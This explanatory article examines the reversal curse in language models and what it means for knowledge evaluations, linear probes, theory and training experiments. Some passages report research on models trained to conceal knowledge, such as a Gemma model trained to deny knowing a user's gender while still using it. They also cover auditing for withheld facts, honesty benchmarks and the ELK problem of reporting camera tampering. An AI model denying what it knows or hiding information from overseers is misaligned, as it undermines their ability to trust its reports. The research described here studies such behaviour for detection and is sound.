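# How one-directional fact storage in language models affects evaluations, probes and the search for hidden knowledge

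## What it means for a language model to know a fact

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. Through training it learns grammar and style, and also facts, such as the capital of France or the name of an actor's mother. A model often stores such a fact in only one direction. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) reported that a model trained on "A is B" fails to produce A when a question supplies B. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name him when asked who her son was.

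A wrong answer from a language model is hard to interpret. The model may never have learned the fact, its weights may store the fact in a form that the question does not retrieve, or it may retrieve the fact but not report it. People who test what models know, try to read facts from a model's internal states, or look for information that a model conceals need to know which of these happened.

### Weights, hidden states and probes

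A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. To write an answer, it picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the probability of its first token given the question, times that of its second token given the question and the first token, and so on. No step in this procedure looks up a fact in a table, so the model produces the name "Tom Cruise" only if the name's tokens have a high probability after the question.

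Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts to make the tokens that actually followed in the training text more likely. The weights hold whatever the model retains from its training text, and they stay fixed while it answers questions. Finetuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of texts, and it changes the weights again. Berglund and colleagues finetuned models on short sentences about invented celebrities, so the researchers knew exactly which facts each model had been trained on and in which order. Text in the prompt doesn't change the weights. If the prompt contains "A is B", a capable model can easily infer "B is A", so the reversal curse concerns what models learn in training rather than whether they can follow the logic.

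A hidden state, also called an activation, is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one token and one layer while it processes a particular text. For each question, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recorded 29 hidden states at the last token of the prompt, each a vector of 2,048 numbers. A different question produces different vectors from the same weights, so the weights may contain a fact that plays no part in the hidden states a given question produces.

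A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's hidden states while the model stays frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the term for image-recognition networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system. Their probe multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, adds a constant vector and turns the result into probabilities for the possible labels. Because the probe is linear, it can succeed only where something like a flat boundary separates the labels.

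To train a probe, a researcher collects a model's hidden states for many texts, labels each one (for example, by whether the model goes on to answer correctly), fits a classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* uses a typical procedure. It rescales the vectors, compresses them to 16 dimensions, fits a logistic regression, and rotates through five splits of the data so that each item is tested once. The researcher must also fit the rescaling and compression on the training data alone, or information about the test items leaks into the probe.

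Held-out items matter even more when the property is factual knowledge. If the probe's training set included the Cruise–Pfeiffer pair, the probe could have learned the fact from its labels, so its success would not be evidence that the model knows it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires a scoring method that was not fitted on the facts under test.

A probe's accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small network for handwritten digits before it was trained, and found that its random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, describes several controls, including comparing the result with a probe on a randomised network. Another is to train a second probe on shuffled labels, which it can get right only by memorising, and subtract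 its score from the first. When a probe passes such controls on held-out items, the property is decodable from the hidden states.

### Seven ways of knowing one fact

Researchers have no agreed test for whether a model knows something. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), a philosophical paper, finds no clear definition of the kind of knowledge language models acquire, or of when to attribute it to them. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compare five definitions from epistemology with the field's usual practice. Researchers usually apply a lenient test, in which a model knows a fact if it correctly fills a blank, as in "The capital of Germany is __". One successful wording is enough, even though the same model may answer Hamburg when the wording changes. The strictest of the five definitions also requires the model to accept everything that follows from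 the fact. A model that can name Tom Cruise's mother but can't name her son would pass the lenient test for knowing who his mother is but fail the strictest one, because her being his mother implies that he is her son.

Listing what a model can do with a fact makes it clearer what the model knows. Suppose its training text contained the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", but never stated the fact with Pfeiffer's name first.

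| What the model can do | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Reproduce the training sentence | Supply the original text up to "Tom Cruise's mother is" and let the model continue |
| Recall the fact from a forward question | "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" |
| Recall the fact from a reverse question | "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" |
| Recognise the answer | Ask the reverse question with four names to choose from |
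| Have the fact decodable from its hidden states | Train a probe on other families and see whether it favours Tom Cruise over other candidates |
| Use the fact in a further judgement | "Does Mary Lee Pfeiffer have a son who acts in films?" |
| Report the fact | Ask directly, where the model's training or its instructions favour silence |

A forward question names the entity that came first in the training text and asks for the one that came second. A reverse question names the second entity and asks for the first. Recall means producing the answer from the question alone, while recognition means picking out or confirming the answer when it is shown.

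A model that passes one test of a fact may fail the next, because it may have learned only to reproduce a sentence as a string. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) calls remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" memorisation, and reserves "knowledge" for what the model can apply across contexts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measure separately whether a fact is encoded and whether it is known. To test encoding, they give the model the Wikipedia passage that leads up to the fact, about a hundred words on average, and have it either continue the passage or answer a question placed after it. They count the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers are correct in at least one of these formats. To count as known, the fact must be given correctly in answer to all four of their questions, two forward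 and two reverse. This report makes a similar distinction. A stored fact is one that the weights let the model reproduce in at least one context. It is also an extractable fact if the model can give it in answer to reworded questions, if necessary after finetuning on questions about other facts.

The reversal curse is the gap between forward and reverse recall. This gap is harder to interpret in a deployed model because outsiders seldom know the order in which its training text gave a fact. Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions about real celebrities tentative for this reason. They only suspect that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name seldom comes before her son's in GPT-4's training text.

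A model that can recall an answer can usually recognise it too, but not always. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a model can generate a correct answer and still assign a higher probability to a wrong one, because it picks its tokens one at a time. The opposite case, in which a model recognises an answer that it cannot recall, matters more here. A model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time. It may also choose correctly because the options include "Tom Cruise" and it learned the fact in the order that leads from him to his mother. In that case, a correct choice shows that the model has stored the fact, but not that it could produce the son's name from the mother's name alone.

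Probes can also test for something closer to recall or to recognition. The hidden state at the end of "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" comes from the question alone, so a probe that finds Tom Cruise there has found something close to recall. Gekhman and colleagues run the question and a candidate answer through the model together and train a classifier to judge from the hidden states whether the answer is correct, which is closer to recognition. They use "hidden knowledge" for the knowledge that such an internal score measures beyond any score based on the model's output probabilities. A probe can still fail when the model recognizes the answer. A model that reliably picks the right name must distinguish it from the wrong ones somewhere in its hidden states, but the distinction may be at another layer or in a form that a linear probe trained on other facts does not detect.

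A decodable fact may also have no effect on what the model does. Belinkov's main objection to probing is that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so a good probe score shows only a correlation. In one experiment he reviews, a linguistic property never varied in the models' training data and so was useless for the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the hidden states. To show that a model uses a fact, researchers need evidence beyond the probe. They can alter the hidden state and see whether the output changes, or set a task that requires the fact, such as the question about a son who acts in films. Fierro and colleagues similarly ask whether a model knows that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami.

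Finally, a model can use a fact while denying that it knows it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) finetuned one of Google's Gemma models on advice that always suited a user of one gender, and trained it to deny knowing the user's gender. The model used the fact when it had to choose between two answers and the right one depended on the user's gender, but it denied knowing the gender when asked directly.

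### Three explanations of a wrong answer

When a model answers "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" with a wrong name or "I don't know", the fact may be absent, meaning that the weights do not enable the model to produce it in any context. It may be unretrieved, meaning that it is in the weights but the question does not bring it into the hidden states. Or it may be withheld, meaning that the model retrieves or acts on it but does not report it. The word "withheld" implies no motive. The model may have been trained to keep a secret, or its training may have made it too cautious about what it discusses. Berglund and colleagues considered that GPT-4 might be declining to discuss private individuals, so they repeated their test on models without such training and still found the gap between the two directions.

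Much of the literature does not distinguish these cases. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) counts it as dishonest behaviour when a model "knows" an answer internally and fails to say it, which could cover a failed retrieval as well as a concealed fact. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, compares what a model says under pressure to lie with its answers to three neutral questions on the same point. It has a separate category, "no belief", for models whose neutral answers are inconsistent or show no knowledge. This category separates ignorance from lying, but it does not separate a fact that the model lacks from one that the neutral questions failed to elicit.

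Telling whether a model lacks a fact or has only failed to retrieve it takes evidence from beyond the question it was asked. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) look for this evidence in the training data of OLMo 2, a family of models whose training corpus is public. They sort answers by whether the corpus contained the material and whether the model answered correctly. Where the corpus contained a fact and the model still got it wrong, they turn to internal measures such as probe scores, interpreting a high score as latent knowledge and a low one as confirmation that training has erased the fact from the weights. The second inference is too strong, because the probe read the hidden states that one question produced, and a fact that the question does not retrieve would give the same low score as an erased fact. The corpus check is also limited, since it establishes that the model was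 trained on the sentence but not that the weights kept it. Success in some other context would prove that the fact is stored. A long and varied run of failures makes absence more likely but cannot prove it.

The same score supports different conclusions depending on whether the model lacks a fact, fails to retrieve it or withholds it. Calderon and colleagues note that more training data or a larger model can supply a missing fact, while better access to what the model already has, for instance by letting it reason before it answers, can help with one it fails to retrieve. Certifying that a model cannot provide some piece of information is harder, because a user may obtain an unretrieved fact by rewording the question or a withheld one by getting round the refusal.

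A probe's null result cannot show whether the model lacks a fact or has stored it but not retrieved it, because in both cases the hidden states contain nothing for the probe to read. A fact the model is withholding is easier to detect because the model has already retrieved it.

Auditors who search a model's internals for concealed knowledge assume, as Cywiński and colleagues argue, that a model must represent a secret internally to act on it. This holds for a secret the model is using, but the audit could still miss a fact that stays unretrieved in the weights until a different prompt brings it out later. An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and accuse a model of hiding the name of Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son when the question didn't cause the model to retrieve it.

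In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed a general form of the auditor's problem, known as ELK. They asked how to train a model to report what it knows about events its overseers cannot check, such as tampering with the cameras they watch through. This is hard because people can supply reliable training answers only for cases they understand, and on those cases a model that reports what a human would believe does just as well as one that reports what it knows.

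## Theory: why training on one order stores a fact for one kind of question

### What the training loss rewards

Training lowers the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. For the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the loss falls when the model gives "Mary" a higher probability after "Tom Cruise's mother is", "Lee" a higher probability after "Mary", and so on. The loss also falls when the model gives "Tom Cruise" a higher probability, but the model predicts that name only from the text before the sentence, so it never has to predict "Tom Cruise" after seeing "Mary Lee Pfeiffer".

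Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, show the asymmetry in a text of just two tokens, x₁ followed by x₂. Training raises the sum

log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₁),

where p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability of x₂ given x₁. By the chain rule of probability, p(x₂ | x₁) p(x₁) equals p(x₁ | x₂) p(x₂). A model that stored one joint distribution and worked out both products from it would therefore get the reverse direction for free. But a language model computes each conditional probability by running its network on a different input, and nothing in the loss makes the results for different inputs agree. One could predict the tokens of a text of length D in D! different orders, and ordinary training covers one of them. Kitouni and colleagues call a model's failure to give the same joint distribution in another order the factorization curse, and treat the reversal curse as one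 case of it.

Adding a copy of each sentence with its tokens reversed doesn't teach a model to answer the reverse question, because the tokens within each name are reversed too. The reversed copy begins "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", whereas a question in ordinary English contains "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and its answer needs "Tom" before "Cruise". Kitouni and colleagues tested this with artificial pairs of keys and values, each several tokens long. Left-to-right training gave 100% accuracy from key to value and 0% from value to key, and adding token-reversed copies changed neither figure. Swapping the key and the value while keeping the tokens within each in order solved the task. But swapping can also teach false facts, since "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply that Bob likes Alice. When they extended the task to one-way relations, a model trained on swapped text that wasn't marked as swapped inferred the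 false converse 44% of the time.

### A toy memory with two facts

A small worked example shows how a fact can be in the weights and still be out of reach of a reverse question. It is an illustration, not a model that anyone trained. Give two sons and their mothers a vector each:

- a₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0) for Tom Cruise, and b₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) for Mary Lee Pfeiffer
- a₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0) for a second son, and b₂ = (0, 0, 0, 1) for his mother

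These vectors are orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and the dot product of any two is 0. The memory is the matrix W = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ. Its first term multiplies b₁ by the dot product of the input with a₁, and its second term does the same with b₂ and a₂. W is a four-by-four matrix with 1s in row 3, column 1 and row 4, column 2, and 0s everywhere else.

For the forward question, the input is a₁:

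W a₁ = b₁(a₁·a₁) + b₂(a₂·a₁) = b₁ × 1 + b₂ × 0 = b₁.

The memory returns the right mother. For the reverse question, the input is b₁:

W b₁ = b₁(a₁·b₁) + b₂(a₂·b₁) = b₁ × 0 + b₂ × 0 = (0, 0, 0, 0).

The output for b₂ is also zero, so a probe that reads the memory's output cannot distinguish the two mothers' sons. In a transformer, a layer adds its output to its input, so the hidden state would be b₁ + 0 = b₁. That state identifies the mother but contains no information about her son, so a probe that reads it would perform at chance on held-out families.

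The fact is nevertheless in the weights, and anyone who can read them can get it out by transposing the matrix, that is, by swapping its rows and columns:

Wᵀ b₁ = a₁(b₁·b₁) + a₂(b₂·b₁) = a₁.

Recognizing the right answer does not require a lookup from mother to son. Suppose the question gives Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name and lists both sons as options. The model can run the forward lookup on each option, which gives W a₁ = b₁ and W a₂ = b₂, and compare the results with b₁, the vector for her name. The dot products are 1 and 0, so it picks Tom Cruise. A transformer has the components for this comparison, because its attention mechanism matches vectors computed at different positions in the text. A probe can use the same shortcut if it reads hidden states computed while both names are in the text, as in the scoring method of Gekhman and colleagues.

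Gradient descent produces this kind of memory by itself. Let the score of each possible answer v be v·Wa₁. One training step on the first fact then adds to W a small multiple of (b₁ − m)a₁ᵀ, where m is the average of the answer vectors weighted by their current probabilities. Since a₁·b₁ = 0, this step changes the output for a₁ but not the output for b₁. This is true for any value of m, so repeating the sentence doesn't change the output for b₁ either.

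### Proofs for one-layer models

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, prove for two simplified models that training on a fact in one order doesn't store it for questions in the reverse order. In the first model, the score of token y after token x is xᵀΘy, where Θ is a matrix of weights. If each token's vector has a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere, the score of token j after token i is Θᵢⱼ, and the score of i after j is Θⱼᵢ. Training on i followed by j raises Θᵢⱼ but not Θⱼᵢ.

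Their second model is a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences of the form "A → B" or "B ← A". Some pairs occur in both orders, which shows that the two arrows are inverses, and the others occur in only one. Under their assumptions, the probability of the correct answer for a pair seen in one order approaches 1 in the trained direction but never exceeds 1/M in the untrained direction, which is the chance of picking it at random from a vocabulary of M tokens. The pairs seen in both orders don't help with the others, because the model's prediction depends only on the row of weights for the entity in the prompt, and training never updates that row if the entity has only appeared last.

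Zhu and colleagues then trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one. It learned its training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than a uniform guess on the 60 missing reversals. The scores linking those pairs in the untrained direction stayed close to zero, so the one-layer result also holds in a deeper model, at least in this setting.

A later proof reaches the same failure by another route and also finds a way out of it. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, make these assumptions:

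- The transformer has one layer, and its attention is fixed so that the entity and the relation in the question always count equally.
- Each entity is one token with its own one-hot vector, a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.
- The vector for the reverse relation ("wife of") is exactly minus the vector for the forward one ("husband of").
- The model's main weight matrix is a product of two trainable matrices, with no limit on its rank.

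The third assumption helps the model by giving it the knowledge that the relations are opposites. The fourth matters because the proof relies on an earlier result about training such a product with gradient descent. Training tends towards the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) among those that score every correct training answer above its rivals by a set margin. Keeping this norm small favours matrices with a simple, repetitive structure.

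One can divide the learned matrix into blocks by kind of input and kind of output. After training on forward facts alone, the block that leads from A-entities to B-entities has positive entries on its diagonal, one for each fact. The block that leads from B-entities back to A-entities is zero. On a reverse question the correct name therefore gets exactly the same score as every other A-name, a margin of zero, and the model can only guess among them. (The theorem assumes at least two pairs and a unique best matrix.)

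The remedy is to add sentences that state no new fact, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". Ma and colleagues prove that, with these "identity bridge" sentences in the training set, the correct answer to every reverse question scores higher than every other answer. A simplified version with one pair of names and no relation tokens shows why. Let a two-by-two matrix hold the score of B after A in its lower left corner and the score of A after B, g, in its upper right. Forward training requires only a 1 in the lower left, so the rows are (0, g) and (1, 0), and the nuclear norm is 1 + |g|, which is smallest when g = 0. Identity sentences also require a 1 in each of the other two corners. The rows become (1, g) and (1, 1), whose nuclear norm is about 2.24 when g = 0 but 2 when g = 1, so filling in the reverse fact now gives a smaller norm than leaving it out.

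So gradient descent tends to produce the zero block on that training set, even though a transformer can represent a nonzero one. The remedy works less well in practice than in the theorem. A finetuned model with a billion parameters answered about half of the reverse questions correctly, and only after Ma and colleagues had rephrased the identity sentences as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which gives the model practice with the reverse relation.

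### Training that hides the first name

If models fail to recall A from B because ordinary training never has them predict A from B, a training method that does should reduce the failure. Masked training hides some tokens of a text and has the model restore them from the words on both sides, so it can turn "A is B" into "[blank] is B". Kitouni and colleagues found that hiding a fixed share of the tokens worked badly on their keys and values (21% forward, 22% backward), partly because an entity may be longer than the gaps the model is trained to fill. Choosing the share at random each time, anywhere from none to all of the tokens, gave 100% in both directions. On a harder task with invented biographies, the same method recovered 68% of names from birth dates, compared with 0% for left-to-right training.

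Masked diffusion models are language models that start from a fully masked text and fill it in step by step. The usual explanation for their advantage on reverse questions is that they are trained to predict in both directions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this explanation is incomplete. Training a model to fill the blank in "[blank] is B", where B is to the right, need not help it answer "B is [blank]", where B is to the left.

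Jeon and colleagues close the gap for a one-layer model by splitting the support that B gives to the answer A into a product, α × Y, where α is the attention from the blank to B and Y is the strength of the stored link from B to A. In models that encode only the relative positions of tokens, position affects α but not Y, so "[blank] is B" and "B is [blank]" use the same stored link. They prove that a training step on "[blank] is B" strengthens this link, and that the part of the step that does so also lowers the loss on "B is [blank]". It is less certain that the blank attends to B in both orders. For rotary encoding, the most common scheme, they show a positive correlation between the two attention scores, but under a statistical assumption that they do not claim holds in practical models.

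Their experiments support the distinction between storage and attention. A one-layer masked model trained only on the forward order correctly answered between 34% and 56% of reverse questions, depending on the length of the text, while a left-to-right model of the same depth answered none correctly. With learned absolute positions, which make the stored link depend on position, the masked model's reverse accuracy dropped to 12% and 28% at the two lengths tested. With ALiBi, a scheme that leaves the match between the blank and B intact and only shifts it by distance, reverse accuracy rose above 99%. LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, showed signs of the same mechanism, although it gave the reverse answer a lower probability than the forward one.

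In the toy memory, masked training amounts to adding a second pair of terms, a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ. The model then answers reverse questions because it has stored the fact twice. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this explanation in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They trained models with masking on three sets of facts, most of them given in both orders, and asked reverse questions about the facts given only forwards. A masked model scored 100%, 60% and 86% on the three sets. When they never hid the first entity, so the model was not trained to predict it, the score fell to 0% on all three. They also found that the hidden states for a fact and its reverse were far apart. The difference between those states often looked the same to a linear probe as the difference between the states for two separate facts. They conclude that the two directions are separate entries, though a link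 that a linear probe cannot detect remains possible.

### Where real transformers break the assumptions

The proofs concern small models with clean data, and some of their assumptions matter much more than others. Exact orthonormality is not crucial. A real model has far more names than dimensions, so its vectors overlap. If a₁·b₁ were 0.1, the toy memory's output for the reverse question would be 0.1 b₁, a scaled-down copy of the vector for the mother's own name, which does not help find the son.

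Separate input and output embeddings matter more. The toy memory uses one vector for Mary Lee Pfeiffer whether the model is reading her name or about to write it. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, point out that most large models have separate vectors for the two roles. They suspect that this kind of split causes the reversal curse, because the model does not represent the entity it recognises in its lower layers and the one it predicts in its upper layers as the same thing. In the toy, the split means that output vectors u₁ and u₂ replace b₁ and b₂ in the stored matrix, giving W = u₁a₁ᵀ + u₂a₂ᵀ, while b₁ remains the input vector for her name. If b₁ is orthogonal to both output vectors, Wᵀb₁ is zero, and an inspector has to start from u₁ to recover a₁. Recognition also gets harder, because the forward lookup returns u₁ while the name in the prompt is b₁,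 so the model needs a learned link between them. It probably has one, since texts repeat names so often that a model must frequently predict a name it has just read.

When Wang and Sun removed the split, ordinary left-to-right transformers learned to reverse facts. Each entity was a single symbol with its own learnable vector, and the training set included many other facts in both directions. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second, ranged from 0.81 to 0.975 for models of 1 to 18 layers. These figures are slightly inflated because they come from the checkpoint that did best on the test facts, but they still show that left-to-right training can produce reversal. Differences in the data explain some of the apparent conflict with Zhu and colleagues' theorem. Wang and Sun used six pairs of relations and picked the direction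 of each test fact at random, so nearly every entity appeared first in some sentences and last in others, whereas in Zhu and colleagues' data the entity at issue never came first.

Natural text resembles Wang and Sun's data in this respect, but it also states many facts in both orders. A model that has read both "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" can store the two statements separately and use one to answer each question. Its success on the reverse question is therefore not evidence that it can infer one order from the other. Names of several tokens also depart from the setting of the proofs, and they make Ma and colleagues' remedy less effective. It worked almost perfectly on one-token names and about 10% of the time on three-token names.

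With many layers and the right training, a model may also learn to store facts differently. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained 12-layer transformers on the family relations of 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, they left out all statements of who someone's father or mother was, though the other statements implied them. All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. Every model trained with little weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) failed on the missing relations. With more weight decay, some models still failed and others were almost always right.

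To see what separated the two groups, Kim and colleagues took one model from each and fitted a matrix to its hidden states for each relation. Multiplying the matrix by two people's vectors shows whether the relation holds between them. In the successful model, these matrices identified the right relative more than 95% of the time at the best layers, and transposing the matrix for "husband" gave a working matrix for "wife". The transposed matrix corresponds to Wᵀ in the toy memory, but here it is in a form the model can use.

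In the failing model, the accuracy of that probe and two simpler ones stayed low, often near the one-third expected from guessing. This is a problem for anyone who relies on probes, because the failing model had learned all the test facts perfectly. Its hidden states must have contained enough information to produce the answers, but none of the three probes could read the relation reliably.

### Predictions for later tests

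If the theory is right, a model that has seen a fact in only one order should answer forward questions about it, but do no better on reverse questions than a model that never saw the fact but can guess a plausible name. More training on the same order, or on paraphrases that keep the names in that order, should not change this. The theories differ on whether training on other facts in both orders helps. Zhu and colleagues' analysis implies that it does not, while experiments by Wang and Sun and by Kim and colleagues suggest that it can when entities appear in both roles.

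A probe's accuracy depends on which names are in the text the model reads. If the text contains only the reverse question, a probe on the hidden states should be at chance for held-out facts. If it beats chance, either the training text contained the reverse order or the model retrieves the answer but fails to write it. If the text also contains the candidate answer, a probe may do well through the forward lookup alone.

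If models recognise the answers to reverse questions by looking up each option in the forward direction, they should choose correctly mainly on facts they can recall forwards, and should fail without the options. Researchers can check this fact by fact. If a model recognised answers to reverse questions about facts it could not recall forwards, it would have to be using some other mechanism.

Inspecting a model's weights should reveal facts that the model fails to give when asked the reverse question. In Ma and colleagues' trained one-layer model, the forward facts are visible as a diagonal in the weight matrix and can be read in either direction. Kim and colleagues' failed probes are not evidence against this, because they fitted their matrices to hidden states instead of reading them off the weights. In a deep model with separate embeddings, an inspector would need to know which weights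 hold the fact and which output vector stands for the name. A cruder method, which needs no access to the weights, is to ask the forward question about every candidate and note whose answer is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. This should recover Tom Cruise if he is on the list.

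## Training experiments: facts taught in one order and asked for in the other

Researchers can test these predictions by teaching a model facts they have made up.

### Invented celebrities and reversed instructions

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 write the names and descriptions of their invented celebrities, and divided them into three sets of 30. One set always gave the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another always gave the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The last set gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed. Every fact appeared in 30 wordings for each order, which made 3,600 short documents. Berglund and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 models on these documents, then asked about each one-order fact in ten wordings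 that the models had not seen.

On forward questions, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, named the right person 96.7% of the time when the description had come first in training, and gave the right description 50.0% of the time when the name had come first. Answers had to match word for word, which is harder for a description than for a name. On reverse questions, the model scored 0.1% for description-first facts and 0.0% for name-first facts. When the question asked for a name, picking one of the 30 at random would have scored 3.3%.

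Berglund and colleagues found that more data did not help models answer reverse questions. With 100 facts per set, each in 100 wordings, the smallest GPT-3 model they tested correctly answered 99.9% of forward questions about description-first facts and none of the reverse questions. Other training settings and another model family did not help either, nor did prompt tuning, which trains only some extra input vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged. But when the fact was in the prompt, after three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it almost without error.

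Instructions gave the same result as facts. Llama-1 models of three sizes were trained on instructions to answer a given question with a given answer. One version of the training text put the question first in each instruction, and the other put the answer first. There were 1,100 question-and-answer pairs, one of which asked about a favourite childhood book and had the answer "Charlotte's Web". For 1,000 of them, the text also showed the question followed by its answer, so the models could learn what following the instruction looks like. The other 100 served as the test. The models answered over 80% of the test questions correctly when the instruction had put the question first, and under 7% when it had put the answer first. Even those few correct answers were probably luck, since a model that repeats a trained answer of the right kind will sometimes hit on the correct one. A model can therefore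 train on an instruction for 20 passes through the data and still not follow it, because the instruction gave the answer before the question.

### Why the log-probabilities matter more than the accuracy

An accuracy of 0% means only that the right name was never the model's top answer. The model could still have rated it far more likely than a wrong name. For the name-first facts, Berglund and colleagues compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set. In one run of the largest model, the averages were −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for the random one, or about 1 in 35,000 and 1 in 29,000. None of the 12 runs, three at each of four model sizes, showed a statistically significant difference.

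This result is more useful to an evaluator than the accuracy, because a model can score 0% even when the question weakly retrieves the fact. Suppose the right name had a probability of 1 in 350. The model's top answer would still be wrong every time, but in 3,500 sampled answers the right name would appear about ten times and any other celebrity's name hardly ever. Comparing the names' probabilities would also identify the right one. Neither method works with the probabilities that Berglund and colleagues measured, because the right name is no more likely to appear than a wrong one.

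The tests weren't very sensitive, since each compared only 30 pairs of names. Judging from the published p-values, a single run could easily have missed a doubling of the right name's probability, and only a rise of roughly threefold or more would have been detectable. But in 11 of the 12 runs, the right name was slightly less likely than the random one. The runs reuse the same facts, so they are not 12 independent results, and the random names may have included some that the model had practised producing after a description. Even so, this pattern would be unlikely if the right name's probability had risen by a small, consistent amount.

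A log-probability also measures only the model's output. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a model might have inferred the reverse fact but fail to give it when asked. To rule that out, a researcher has to look at the model's hidden states as well.

### Biographies learned from scratch

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, because models don't normally acquire facts from a few thousand sentences added at the end of training. Each biography began with the person's name and gave six attributes: date of birth, city of birth, university, major, employer and the employer's city. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested the models on questions about the other half.

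With varied enough biographies, the models could recall nearly everyone's date of birth and 98% of majors from the name. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested the reverse direction, which they call inverse search. Their easiest question gave all six attributes and asked only for the person's first name, and accuracy was close to zero. It was still close to zero when each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled, and when they used 50 times as much data and models 5.5 times as large.

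The models had been finetuned on the same reverse questions about up to 50,000 other people. Finetuning on questions about other facts is a standard way to elicit what a model has stored, but here it elicited nothing in the reverse direction. An evaluator who asked only from the attributes would see no sign of facts that the model can give when asked from the name.

Accuracy rose only when Allen-Zhu and Li moved the name after some of the attributes in the training text, so that the question no longer reversed the training order. Their conclusion that language models cannot do inverse search at all holds for data in which names almost always come before attributes. It is too strong as a general claim, because Wang and Sun, as well as Kim and colleagues, later trained small transformers to reverse facts.

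GPT-4 showed a similar gap on familiar texts. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it could produce the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. Its training data probably contained the novel almost only in the original order. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that GPT-4 could recall the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one, and recalling the verse with that number. This works because online Bibles print numbers both before and after verses, so the training data includes both the verse-to-number and number-to-verse orders that the method needs.

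### Tracing answers back to training documents

Influence functions can test this without invented facts. They estimate how much more likely a model would have been to give a certain answer if a particular training document had been weighted more heavily. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied them to pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. The method compares the change in the weights that would make the answer more likely with the change that the document produced in training. A document changes the weights only through the model's predictions of its text, so one that states a fact in the opposite order should have little influence on the answer.

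For the prompt "Water is composed of" and the answer "hydrogen and oxygen", the most influential passage found for the largest model studied was a text about hydrogen cars that contains the same sentence. In that passage, the word "water" mattered most as input and "hydrogen" mattered most as a word to predict.

The results on word order are consistent with this. As Berglund and colleagues summarise them, documents that matched the order of the question and answer were far more influential than documents with the opposite order. The opposite-order documents seemed to help only by making the answer's words more likely whatever the question. Likewise, when a model had to translate English into Mandarin, training examples with the English first had much more influence than those with the Mandarin first.

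This extends the finding to ordinary pretraining, though less directly than an experiment would. The influence scores depend on several approximations, and the models are private, so outsiders cannot leave out the documents in question and retrain a model to measure their effect.

### Facts that a model can recall but not use

A model may answer the forward question perfectly and still fail at a different task that depends on the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li started with models that could recall nearly everyone's birth month and major, then finetuned them on questions that required one further step. Some questions depended on the birth month. For others, they gave each of 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99, which the model had to learn during finetuning. In one version the model answered immediately, and in the other it first wrote out the attribute, such as "October".

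| Question | Guessing | Answering at once | Writing the attribute first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was this person born in a later month than that one? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
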